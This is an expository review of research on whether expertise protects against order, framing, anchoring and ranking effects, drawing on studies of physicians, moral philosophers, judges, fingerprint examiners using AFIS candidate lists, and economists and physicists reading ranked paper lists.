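Recency is the tendency to give too much weight to information that arrives late. Physicians also worry about the opposite mistake, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis early and then interprets everything else as support for it. Psychologists call this information distortion.

Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, measured information distortion using three written patient cases, each with two competing diagnoses. In one case, for example, the patient's fatigue could have come from diabetes or depression. The 102 physicians in the main group first read facts that favoured one of the diagnoses. They then read a series of neutral facts and rated how far each favoured one diagnosis or the other. A control group of 36 rated the same facts in random order and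 without being told about a patient, so they had no reason to favour either diagnosis. Distortion was the difference between a physician's rating and the control group's average, counted as positive when it was in the direction of the diagnosis the physician currently thought more likely.

Physicians in the main group shifted their ratings towards the leading diagnosis, and shifted them further when they believed in it more strongly. Kostopoulou and colleagues report that this distortion averaged 1.04 points on a 21-point scale among physicians with more than ten years in practice and 1.78 among the rest. Years in practice can't be randomly assigned, so some other difference between the groups may explain the gap. Even so, the gap is better evidence that experience helps than anything in the recency experiments.

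The distortion was also among the smallest that researchers had measured in any group. Salespeople have shown more distortion than auditors. Professional habits may therefore offer some protection, but these studies used different tasks, so they can't show how much.

Two follow-up studies gave the same cases to another 181 family physicians and trainees in Britain, and asked them to rate separately how well each fact supported each diagnosis. On average the physicians marked down the support for the leading diagnosis's rival by about one point on an 11-point scale, but hardly exaggerated the support for the leading diagnosis. This may be because medical training teaches doctors to list several diagnoses and then rule them out. In other experiments, consumers choosing between products such as backpacks and apartments exaggerated the support for the leading option about as much as they marked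 down the support for its rival.

Distortion can reinforce itself. A physician who slightly favours diabetes discounts the next sign of depression, becomes more confident of diabetes, and then more readily discounts the sign after that. In the follow-up studies, greater confidence in the leading diagnosis was associated with more distortion of the next fact. But physicians' final estimates depended mostly on their initial ones, and distortion added only a small effect. A computer's suggestion could start the same process if the physician sees it before reading the case.

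### Primacy and recency in the same case

The third patient in each study shows how these two tendencies can coexist. After the neutral facts, physicians read three facts that contradicted the opening ones. For half the physicians, the opening facts favoured one diagnosis and the closing facts favoured the other. The rest read the two sets in the opposite order. By the end everyone had read the same information, and the correct answer was that the two diagnoses were equally likely.

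In the 2012 study, 49% of physicians finally favoured the diagnosis suggested at the start, about 45% favoured its rival, and 6% called the two equally likely. Of those who initially accepted the early suggestion, 56% still favoured it at the end, and physicians who distorted the evidence more were more likely to do so. In the follow-up studies, 34% favoured the diagnosis suggested first, 54% favoured the one suggested last, and 12% correctly judged them equally likely.

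Distortion and belief adjustment have opposite effects here. A physician who favours diabetes discounts the evidence for depression as it arrives, which helps the early diagnosis. But three clear signs of depression still favour depression after she discounts them, and if belief adjustment is right, they weaken a confident belief in diabetes more than a hesitant one. The final diagnosis depends on which effect is stronger, so a physician can distort every fact in favour of her first diagnosis and still abandon it.

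Primacy should be stronger when facts are ambiguous, because they leave more room for interpretation. In support of this, research on consumers shows that people generally distort unclear evidence more than clear evidence, but the British physicians distorted neutral and clear facts about equally.

The rating form may explain why the studies' results differed. In the 2012 study, physicians rated each fact on a single scale running from one diagnosis to the other, whereas the follow-ups used a separate scale for each diagnosis. The follow-up researchers suspect that the separate scales forced physicians to acknowledge the evidence for the rival diagnosis. They identified no other difference in method, but the studies involved different physicians, and nobody randomly assigned them to a form. If the form was responsible, it mostly moved physicians from one wrong answer to the other, since the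 share who recognized that the evidence was balanced rose by only 6 percentage points.

In all of these experiments, physicians received the contrary facts without asking, whereas in a consultation they have to ask for them. Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney, in *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, traced how 84 family physicians gathered information about a patient whose symptoms pointed partly to the heart and partly to muscles or bones. Forty-seven of them gave only the muscle-or-bone diagnosis, although they should also have considered the heart because of the risk of death. The study did not vary the order of the facts, so it doesn't show how many of the 47 had settled on a diagnosis too early. But a physician who has done so may never ask the question that would change her mind, in which case she gets no late evidence that could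 produce a recency effect.

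## Experts compared with non-experts

Chapman's experiment included only doctors, and McNeil's asked doctors, patients and students to imagine being ill, so neither is a good test of whether professional skill makes people harder to influence. A better test gives experts and non-experts the same task on a subject the experts know well.

Several of these tests have involved moral philosophers, because philosophers often judge a theory by imagining a case and asking whether what the theory implies about it seems right. When experiments showed that laypeople's judgements depend on things like the order of the cases, some philosophers replied that trained philosophers would be less affected. This reply, known as the expertise defence, became popular around 2010, when nearly all the experiments had used laypeople, mostly American undergraduates, according to Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of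 Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*.

### The trolley problem in two orders

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave the same moral cases to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Two of the cases come from the trolley problem, a puzzle that most philosophers know. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

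People's opinions of Push stay much the same wherever it appears, but their opinions of Switch depend on what they have just read. Those who have condemned pushing the man tend to condemn flipping the switch too, whereas those who start with Switch often accept it and then condemn pushing anyway. People are therefore more likely to rate the two actions the same if they see Push first. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments* (2011) gives the share of each group who did so:

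| Group | Switch first | Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD who work on ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The ethicists' 25-point shift makes it unlikely that they are immune to influence. But it comes from only 91 people and has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so it is not evidence that ethicists are easier to influence than anyone else. The researchers got similar results with cases about moral luck (a drunk driver who hits a tree or a girl) and about acts and omissions (snatching away a drowning person's life vest or failing to offer one).

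Schwitzgebel and Cushman think the effect comes partly from a wish to be consistent. Someone who has just called pushing wrong needs a reason to call flipping the switch acceptable. If that is right, philosophical training might even strengthen the effect, since philosophers presumably care about consistency at least as much as other people.

### More time and more familiarity

Philosophers answering a survey may not use their expertise. They may read quickly, and many of them work on logic or the philosophy of science and have never thought hard about trolley problems. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to create the conditions in which expertise was most likely to help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, so the two groups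 had similar amounts of education. They also asked the philosophers how well they knew the problems.

Everyone rated Switch and either Push or a new case called Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. On a scale where 4 is neutral and higher numbers are worse, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The share who rated Push and Switch the same was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, it was 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first.

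The researchers found no significant difference between philosophers and other academics, but this doesn't prove that order affected both groups equally. The paper's percentages imply that order changed the share of equal ratings by about 14 points among philosophers and about 27 among the others, a difference Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention as a trend just short of significance. Philosophers may really be less susceptible, although the trend in their earlier study ran the other way. Chance seems a better explanation than expertise in ethics, because the share rose by 30 points among professors specializing in ethics (from 26% to 56%) but by only 10 among the remaining philosophers (from 42% to 52%).

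To test whether reflection helps, the researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, then made them wait 15 seconds before the question appeared. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on their first trolley case instead of 49. They evidently used the time to think, because only 39% gave their two cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the other participants. But the order of the cases influenced both groups about equally. The extra thought lasted only a minute or so, much less than a philosopher would spend on an article about trolley cases, so the experiment doesn't show what longer reflection would do.

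### Lives saved and lives lost

The 2015 study also included a version of a framing problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200 of them, and Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. B also saves 200 people on average (0.25 × 800), but its result is uncertain. The other wording describes the same programs in terms of deaths, so 600 people will die under A, and under B there is a one-in-four chance that nobody will die. Some participants first read a similar problem about a nuclear accident.

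Most people prefer the certain result when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Philosophers showed the same pattern. In the first problem they read, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble with the "saved" wording and 79% with the "die" wording, a difference of 47 points. Among the other academics, 43% and 83% chose the gamble, a difference of 40 points.

The effect was 7 points larger among philosophers than among people with similar education, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so philosophers could be at most about 3 points less affected. This is much stronger evidence against the expertise defence than the trolley results are.

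Each participant then read a second problem with the opposite wording, and the choices moved closer to an even split. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "will die" in the same way. If so, the certain option is better in the "saved" wording, and people who switch are not making a mistake. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have mattered just as much in the second problem, and that philosophers who knew this type of problem would have realized that the numbers were exact. The first reply is not decisive, since seeing both wordings in a row might itself suggest that the numbers are exact. The second seems stronger, because 62% of the philosophers said they knew about framing effects and those who did were not noticeably less affected.

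About 77% of the philosophers said they were familiar with the trolley problem and the principle behind it, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on the matter before the experiment, and 20% said they were experts on it. The order effect was not significantly smaller in any of these groups than among the other philosophers, and the trends were towards larger effects. These comparisons were imprecise, because the researchers could reliably detect a difference only if the order effect, measured as an odds ratio, was roughly three to five times as strong in one subgroup as in the other. Participants also rated their own expertise and stability, after answering the cases.

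This surprised the researchers. They still doubt that order would influence someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem. They may well be right, since she had settled on an answer and defended it in print, but a survey of several hundred professors can't show whether order affects such rare experts.

Philosophers are not unusual in this respect. The researchers cite a study by Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects on the disease problem than college students did. They also cite a 1998 meta-analysis in which the type of participant did not significantly affect the size of framing effects.

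### Choosing a principle to fit the judgment

Experts are usually better than other people at giving reasons. This skill could protect them from order effects if they reason from principles to judgments, or it could help them defend whatever judgment the order of the cases has produced.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked at this by asking about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would justify treating Push and Switch differently, because the man's death is the means of saving the five in Push but only a side effect in Switch. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when they had seen Switch first, and 46% when they had seen Push first.

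The difference was larger when the order of the moral luck cases also encouraged the same kind of answer. When both pairs were in the order that encouraged unequal ratings, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both were in the opposite order. Among philosophers with a PhD who worked on ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. All of the philosophers had read every case before they answered. The order of the trolley cases had no such effect on non-philosophers, perhaps because they did not connect the abstract question with the trolley cases they had read much earlier. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophical skill in such cases consists largely of finding principles to justify judgments that have the same causes as everyone else's.

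The 2015 study did not support this. In it, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first. The margin of error rules out a difference as large as the original 16 points in the expected direction. But the researchers had dropped the moral luck cases and added the disease problem, and half the participants had the delay. Only 66 philosophers who didn't know about the earlier research were in conditions close to the original ones, which is too few to settle the matter.

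Another result showed some sign of the same process. Among philosophers who had read about the lever, 32% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than harming someone impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing a man by hand. A single example apparently influenced which general principle some of them accepted. But this later work has not directly replicated the shift from 70% to 28%, and it would be unwise to rely on that finding.

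### Where philosophers did better

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found the more favourable evidence for philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, they tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople in a preregistered online experiment. In one case, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the noise will divert the shark towards a fisherman. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noise. Some read a version of the statement that ended with the swimmers being saved, and others read one that ended with the fisherman being killed.

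The wording significantly influenced laypeople but not philosophers. The disease problem influenced both groups and had the largest effect of the five. Two other effects, the decoy effect and mental accounting, were significant in both groups only under a looser statistical test. In the decoy effect, adding an inferior option changes how people judge the others. In mental accounting, people treat the same cost differently depending on how they categorize it. Describing a case from a different person's point of view had no detectable effect on either group, although earlier researchers had reported one.

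Averaged over the five cases, the effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but not significantly so. In their preprint *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, Wiegmann and Horvath (2020) report that philosophers were less biased in the shark case and the disease problem. In reply to a reader's question, they said that they had not corrected for multiple comparisons, and that with a correction the philosophers' advantage would remain significant for the disease problem but not for the shark case.

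Philosophers' better-supported advantage is therefore on the type of problem where Schwitzgebel and Cushman found none. The comparison groups may explain the disagreement. Horvath and Wiegmann compared philosophers with laypeople, whereas the 2015 study compared them with other academics who had graduate degrees. If long education makes people read such problems a little more carefully, philosophers would do better than the general public but no better than chemists or historians. This is only a possibility, because the two teams also used different versions of the problem.

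Expertise can also appear to increase susceptibility to order effects. Horvath describes an experiment in which he, Wiegmann and Meyer gave people a version of Push with two options, pushing the man or doing nothing, and a version with four intermediate options added. The order of the versions had a highly significant effect on expert ethicists' judgments of the original two options but no significant effect on laypeople's. In another experiment he describes, philosophers were somewhat more consistent than laypeople in judging different versions of a thought experiment about a machine that simulates a happy life, but 29% of the philosophers still gave inconsistent answers.

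Horvath concludes that the protection philosophers hoped expertise would provide is "largely a myth". He applies a demanding standard, asking whether experts are substantially more resistant to these effects across a wide range of cases. Philosophers need roughly that much resistance to ignore the experiments altogether, but a much smaller advantage could be enough for a hospital deciding who should check a prescription. The results leave room for a small advantage on some tasks.

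### Environmental economists and carbon offsets

Defaults have had far less testing of this kind. The carbon-offset experiment by Löfgren and colleagues found no significant default effect among environmental economists, but it was even less informative than its reported margins suggest. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 33.0% to 45.4% for the share who paid when the default was not to pay. That width fits a group of about 240 people, the size of the whole sample. The percentages imply that this group had only 89 members, so the interval should run from about 29% to 49%. Reliably detecting the observed 4-point difference between the two defaults would have required about 2,500 people in each group.

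Splitting the results by price leaves groups too small to show whether economists resisted the default. Among those flying from outside Europe, for whom the price was 40 euros instead of 10, the share who paid was lowest when paying was the default (3 of 21, compared with 7 of 33 when the default was not to pay).

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. The earlier studies of inexperienced people involved pensions, organ donation and insurance, where the options may be harder to compare and the decision easier to postpone. Non-economists might also have ignored a preselected button about a 10-euro offset. Testing this would require giving the same form to another group, such as historians registering for their own conference, and recruiting several times as many people.

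### Knowledge and the pull of a number

Anchoring offers the best chance of finding out when knowledge helps, because researchers have studied it in so many groups. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten) combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If people's estimates follow a bell curve, this puts the average member of one group above about 80% of the other group. The effect remained large after corrections for publication bias, unlike the average effect of nudges.

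An earlier version of the same analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, lists knowledge among the factors that reduce anchoring and reports the same pattern in a separate preregistered study of 1,968 people. The abstract of the published version no longer mentions knowledge. The two versions cover almost the same number of results, so the effect may not have disappeared, but the omission is a reason not to put much weight on the finding.

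Another problem with comparing professionals and laypeople is that people are not randomly assigned to professions. Those who become judges or surgeons may differ from others in numerical ability, age or caution. The preprint *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* reports two preregistered experiments that avoided this problem by manipulating people's expertise before they estimated quantities by eye. The resulting experts showed less anchoring than novices. This is good evidence that expertise itself can reduce anchoring, at least for a narrow perceptual skill. It is less clear how far the finding applies to professions in which people take years to learn to weigh many kinds of evidence.

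One theory that fits these results is that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose a specialist thinks 10 to 15 tablets is reasonable after an operation, and a novice thinks 5 to 40 is. With an anchor of 2, the specialist stops at 10 and the novice at 5. With an anchor of 60, they stop at 15 and 40. Raising the anchor from 2 to 60 therefore changes the specialist's answer by 5 tablets and the novice's by 35. In this theory, expertise narrows the range of plausible answers, but the anchor still determines where in that range the expert's answer falls. The experiments were also mostly consistent with a rival theory, in which the anchor changes how people use the number scale rather than what they believe about the quantity.

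Medical training seems to do less to reduce anchoring. In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 124 people, from students to practising physicians. Each scenario included a number from someone else's earlier assessment. The number influenced participants' answers, and the effect did not vary significantly with their level of training. However, with 124 people spread over several levels, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and it included no one without medical training.

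Participants relied more on the number when it came from someone with greater expertise. Liaw and colleagues point out that this is reasonable, because such a person is more likely to be right, but the influence is just as strong when the expert is wrong. This kind of anchoring is partly ordinary trust in a colleague. More training might help physicians judge better whose assessments deserve trust, without making them less responsive to numbers in general.

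In court, the anchor often comes from someone with an obvious interest in the decision. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants who chose prison terms, damages and other legal quantities. The average anchoring effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without one. The second figure is probably larger because studies without a control group compare a high anchor with a low one and so capture the influence of both.

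Bystranowski and colleagues found preliminary evidence that legal expertise affects the strength of anchoring. They contrast this with the common view that legal professionals do no better than laypeople, which suggests that the professionals were less affected. The finding is tentative and needs further research, because most of the other factors they examined made no significant difference and they found signs of publication bias. They report a similar pattern in Orr and Guthrie's meta-analysis of simulated negotiations, *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, where the average effect was smaller among professional negotiators, but not significantly.

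Even if legal professionals are less easily influenced than non-experts, they are far from immune. In a series of studies by Englich and colleagues, participants, including professional judges, gave longer sentences when a prosecutor asked for longer ones. They tended to follow the prosecutor's figure even when they knew it was random.

Legal training may help a judge decide how serious an offence is, but not how many months of prison that amounts to. Similarly, Kahneman and colleagues found that jurors setting punitive damages largely agreed about how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was and how severely to punish it, but varied widely in the dollar amounts they set. If anchors mostly act when people convert a judgement into a number, someone can be an expert on the facts and still depend on whatever number is nearby.

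### When expertise seems to help

Chess is the clearest case of an expert skill, because players get prompt feedback on thousands of positions and a computer can check their moves. Horvath describes a study in which the order of presentation affected how chess masters solved problems, but did not affect grandmasters. An international master loses to an average club player in fewer than one game in a hundred, so even players far better than amateurs can be susceptible to order effects. Horvath suspects that resistance is a by-product of only the very highest levels of skill. One study of chess is limited evidence for that, but it would explain why resistance is hard to find in fields where people have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

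Philosophers have very few chances to learn from feedback. The trolley problem has no agreed answer, and nobody tells a philosopher that she would have judged a case differently had she read it second. Physicians are somewhere in between. They eventually learn whether some of their diagnoses were right, but hear little about how many of the tablets they prescribe go unused. Even good feedback on the outcome may not reveal the influence of a default or presentation order, because a surgeon sees only one version of the screen.

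Expertise should also help when it narrows the range of acceptable answers. This would explain why trained estimators showed less anchoring, and it is consistent with physicians readily overriding the generic-drug default for Synthroid. If so, expertise would offer little protection to a surgeon choosing between 12 tablets and 15.

An expert's skill must also be the one the task requires. A philosopher who can explain framing effects to a class has not necessarily practised noticing one in a problem she is reading for the first time. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that organizations might do better to change the choice architecture or train people with feedback than to rely on logical training, warnings or instructions to think carefully.

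None of these conditions is precise enough to predict how a particular group of experts will respond to a particular presentation. Horvath and Wiegmann make this point about philosophers: nobody could have inferred their advantage in the shark case from their training alone. Similarly, a hospital that expects its senior physicians to ignore a default would have to test this by varying the default, preferably on the decision in question, because resistance on one task is weak evidence of resistance on another.

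## Ranked lists in the ordinary work of fingerprint examiners and researchers

Experts may be unusually careful when they know they are being tested, so the best place to vary how a decision is presented is in their real work. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, and his colleagues did this by placing altered lists of fingerprints in examiners' normal casework. By using prints whose source they know, researchers can also count the examiners' mistakes.

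### From a smudged print to a list of candidates

Fingerprints left at crime scenes are partial and often smudged. Gibb and Riemen (2023) explain in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* that an examiner first decides whether such a mark is clear enough to search, then uploads it to an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS). The software, the examiner or both record the points where ridges end or divide. The system searches its database, which may hold millions of prints, for similar arrangements of points and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. An examiner compares the mark with the top candidates, typically 10 to 20, and decides whether any came from the same finger.

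The examiner, not the search system, decides whether a candidate print has the same source as the mark. Engineers designed these systems to find the most similar prints, not to determine their source, as the American Association for the Advancement of Science points out in a review of fingerprint science (AAAS, 2017). The examiner can identify a candidate as the source, exclude it, or call the comparison inconclusive. A second examiner typically checks identifications, so a match that the first examiner misses may never be reviewed.

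Missed matches are also much more common than wrong identifications. Gibb and Riemen cite a large American test in which examiners wrongly identified a print 0.1% of the time and wrongly excluded one 7.5% of the time. Those examiners knew they were taking part in a study, and they compared one pair of prints at a time, without a ranked list.

### Moving the true match

Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, gave 23 examiners 3,680 AFIS lists containing 55,200 comparisons. That is 15 candidates per list and, if the examiners shared the work equally, 160 lists each. Some lists included the matching print. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) reports that the researchers put it at the very top, near the top, near the bottom or at the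 very bottom.

In ordinary casework, a true match may rank low on the list because the mark is poor, and examiners would probably miss more of those matches even if they ignored the ranking. The researchers chose the true match's position themselves, so they could separate the effect of rank from the difficulty of the comparison.

The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners missed it, either by excluding it or by calling it inconclusive. The effect seems to have been strongest when they spent little time on the comparison. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) add that Dror's examiners spent longest on whichever print was at the top (*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*). The simplest explanation for the missed matches is therefore that examiners looked less carefully at prints further down.

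False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, and examiners made them even when the correct match was present lower down. This is the more worrying result because an innocent person becomes a suspect, and an examiner who believes she has found the source has little reason to keep looking.

The similarity of the prints, rather than their rank, might explain the false identifications. An AFIS puts the most similar prints first, so if the researchers moved only the matching print, the wrong candidates near the top would also have been the hardest to tell apart from the mark. Dror and Wertheim's summary mentions moving only the match, but Stewart and Kukucka describe the whole list as shuffled, which would rule this explanation out. Either way, it does not apply to the missed matches, since the researchers controlled where the matching prints appeared.

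### Why examiners look at the top first

Examiners have good reason to pay attention to a candidate's rank because, unlike the random numbers that anchored judges' sentences, it is usually informative. Dror and Wertheim note that most successful searches rank the match first. A large gap between the first two scores is particularly informative. *Next Generation Identification system*, a validation study of the FBI's matching software, found that the first candidate was the true match in 99.3% of trials where it outscored the second by at least 1,200 points.

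However, a candidate's rank is informative only if the right print is on the list, and often it isn't. CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, reports on blind proficiency tests, in which a laboratory adds prints from known sources to its examiners' casework without telling them. The correct source appeared among the top ten results for 41.7% of the prints searched, compared with the 53.4% expected from the prints' quality. When the source is missing, the first candidate is the closest lookalike in the database. Gibb and Riemen warn that lookalikes become more likely as databases grow.

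A high rank is also weaker support for an identification than it may seem, because the software ranks candidates by the same ridges the examiner will compare. A smudge that leads the software to score an innocent person's print as similar to the mark may well mislead the examiner too. Rank is a good reason to look at a candidate first, but an examiner who also lets it lower her standard for declaring a match is partly counting the same evidence twice.

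Examiners can easily lower that standard without noticing. AAAS says they have no objective criteria for choosing which conclusion to report. CSAFE found that 17 certified examiners at Houston's crime laboratory, with 5 to 36 years of experience, differed widely in how often they associated a print with someone in the database.

Dror and Wertheim also found that the matching prints' scores did not affect examiners. This is odd if the examiners were deferring to the software, since the scores contain more detailed information than the order. It makes more sense if much of the effect came from examiners paying less attention as they worked down the list.

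### Hiding the case and the candidate

The best-known fingerprint error began with an AFIS search. In 2004 three FBI examiners concluded that a print found on a bag of detonators after the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An independent examiner hired by Mayfield agreed. The authorities held Mayfield for two weeks before investigators found a better match, a man already under suspicion. The official inquiry, quoted by AAAS, found that after seeing about ten points of unusual similarity, the FBI examiners began to find features in the crime-scene print that Mayfield's prints had suggested but that were not there. According to AAAS, knowing that Mayfield was a Muslim also influenced them.

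One remedy is for the examiner to analyse the mark and record its features before seeing any candidate, much as a radiologist might read a scan before seeing an AI system's findings. Forensic scientists call this linear sequential unmasking. It makes the examiner less likely to find features in a blurred mark just because she has seen them in a clear print, though she can still make mistakes about the mark.

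The Dutch national police combine this with several other precautions, which Gibb and Riemen describe. Examiners do not see candidates' names or the details of the crime, and they do not handle cases from their own region. When one examiner reports a match, two others analyse the mark independently, and only then see the print that the first examiner chose. If they disagree, the case can go to three more. When a search fails, the examiner marks the features again and repeats the search, and if that fails too, another examiner tries. Repeating failed searches gives examiners more chances to find a missed match, which checking only the reported matches would not.

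The case for hiding the details of a crime from examiners rests mostly on experiments showing that such details can influence them. In one that Stewart and Kukucka cite, examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another, Dror covertly gave five experts pairs of prints they had declared matches about five years earlier, and told them the prints came from the Mayfield case. Most changed their minds, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

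Some of the five experts might have changed their minds even without the misleading story. AAAS describes a study in which 72 examiners redid comparisons they had made seven months before, with no such story, and repeated only 30% of their earlier false exclusions. Examiners are evidently not very consistent on difficult prints, and five experts are too few to show how much the story added to that inconsistency.

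Other results suggest that the influence of context is limited. *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* examined the earlier decision about whether a mark is good enough to use. Examiners were no more likely to call a mark suitable after learning that another examiner had done so. Examiners who had rejected marks in a neutral setting mostly rejected them again when the marks reappeared as part of a major case. Context affected certified examiners less, but it still affected them. The researchers suggest that training may help, though certified examiners may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

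The number of errors these precautions prevent in working laboratories is harder to determine. AAAS considers limiting examiners' exposure to context the most effective way to reduce bias. It notes that the FBI's laboratory had adopted such procedures but most laboratories had not. OSAC (2025), the American body that develops forensic standards, still lists the effects of context on fingerprint examiners as a subject needing research.

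### Shuffling the list

The obvious remedy for the effect of rank is to shuffle the candidates and hide their scores. The Dutch police have considered doing both, but Gibb and Riemen say the idea needs more research first.

Stewart and Kukucka's experiment gives some idea of what hiding the scores might achieve, although it tested members of the public on faces rather than examiners on fingerprints. They showed 149 people a photograph of a robber and three candidates that facial recognition software had supposedly found. The researchers had randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the top score as most similar to the robber, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the others. But the scores did not affect whom they identified. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with the highest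 score and 33.6% the one with the lowest.

The candidate with a score of 98 also always came first, so the experiment can't show whether rank or score affected the ratings. Neither had a detectable effect on identifications, although with 110 people an effect of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed. Many participants may not have been very attentive, since only 14% made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had read. In a separate task, they most often misidentified the candidate who had been described, again at random, as having previous convictions for similar crimes. On this evidence, removing criminal records from the screen would help more than removing scores.

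Shuffling could also increase the number of missed matches. As an invented example, suppose an examiner misses 5% of true matches listed first and 15% of those listed anywhere else, and that 95% of true matches are listed first. She then misses 5.5% overall. If someone shuffles her list of 15 candidates, most true matches move to places where she looks less carefully, and she misses about 14%. An examiner who knew the order was random might look at every candidate with equal care. But if she still looked less carefully at candidates lower on the list, shuffling would make false identifications less likely and missed matches more likely.

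A laboratory could avoid this trade-off by keeping the ranking for the first search and hiding it from the examiners who check the result. The Dutch procedure comes close, although the checkers still know that a colleague picked out the print.

### Economists and the first paper in the email

Researchers also use ranked lists to decide what to read. Every Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. The list averaged 20 papers in 2013 and 2014. If the best paper tends to come first, readers could favor it for its quality, so a study of the list has to separate the effect of a paper's position from that of its quality.

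In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues relied on the way the NBER numbered its papers. Each paper got the next available number once staff had completed some administrative checks, and the email listed papers in that order. Authors couldn't predict how long the checks would take, and the employee who compiled the list said that none had ever asked about their place on it. Papers by highly cited authors were no more likely to come first than others. Position depended on the day of submission and the length of the delay, so the researchers adjusted for both.

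The study reports that the first paper in each week's email received 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations than the others. These figures are slightly too low because the researchers read differences on a logarithmic scale directly as percentages. The correct figures are about 39%, 34% and 31%. The citation estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1% to 69%.

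Readers with academic email addresses were only slightly less affected than subscribers overall. In the abstract of their working paper, Feenberg and colleagues conclude that list placement can have an influence "even among expert searchers". Academic addresses are a rough measure of expertise, since students have them too. The citations are better evidence of the effect on experts, because the people who cite an economics paper are mostly researchers who have written one themselves.

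Feenberg and colleagues think that busy readers look at the first few papers and then move on. Consistent with this, the advantage in views was larger in long lists than in short ones and smaller in July and August, when academics may have more time, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The last paper also got more views and downloads than expected from its position, which suggests that readers don't simply tire as they go down the list.

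### Physicists and the four o'clock deadline

Physicists use a similar list on arXiv, an online repository that announces new papers every weekday, roughly in order of arrival. *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2009) studied a period when papers that arrived just after the 4 p.m. deadline (US Eastern time) went to the top of the next day's list. Many authors knew this, and in astrophysics the ten minutes after the deadline brought five times as many submissions as any ten-minute period outside the first half hour.

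First place in this list was therefore partly a sign of quality, or at least of the authors' confidence. Astrophysics papers that arrived in those ten minutes had a median of 20 citations several years later, compared with 9 for papers that arrived more than half an hour after the deadline. To separate the effect of position from that of self-selection, Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that reached first place by accident, usually because nobody submitted in the rush that day. The table shows how far the median first-place paper exceeded papers lower on the list.

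| Field | Citations, all first-place papers | Citations, accidental first place | Downloads, all first-place papers | Downloads, accidental first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +82% | +53% |
| High-energy physics, theory | +50% | +38% | +61% | +44% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | +100% | +71% | +58% | +46% |

Papers that reached the top by accident still did better than those lower down, even though the daily order disappeared from the site after the announcement. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that a few extra readers on the first day produce a few early citations, which then attract more.

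The accidental papers were not quite a random sample. In the two high-energy fields, Haque and Ginsparg counted any paper that arrived more than 20 minutes after the deadline as accidental, so some may have come from authors who aimed for the top of the list but were slow. Asian papers also tended to land in the middle of the list, because the 4 p.m. New York deadline falls in the middle of the night in much of Asia. These papers received about 30% fewer citations than European and North American ones.

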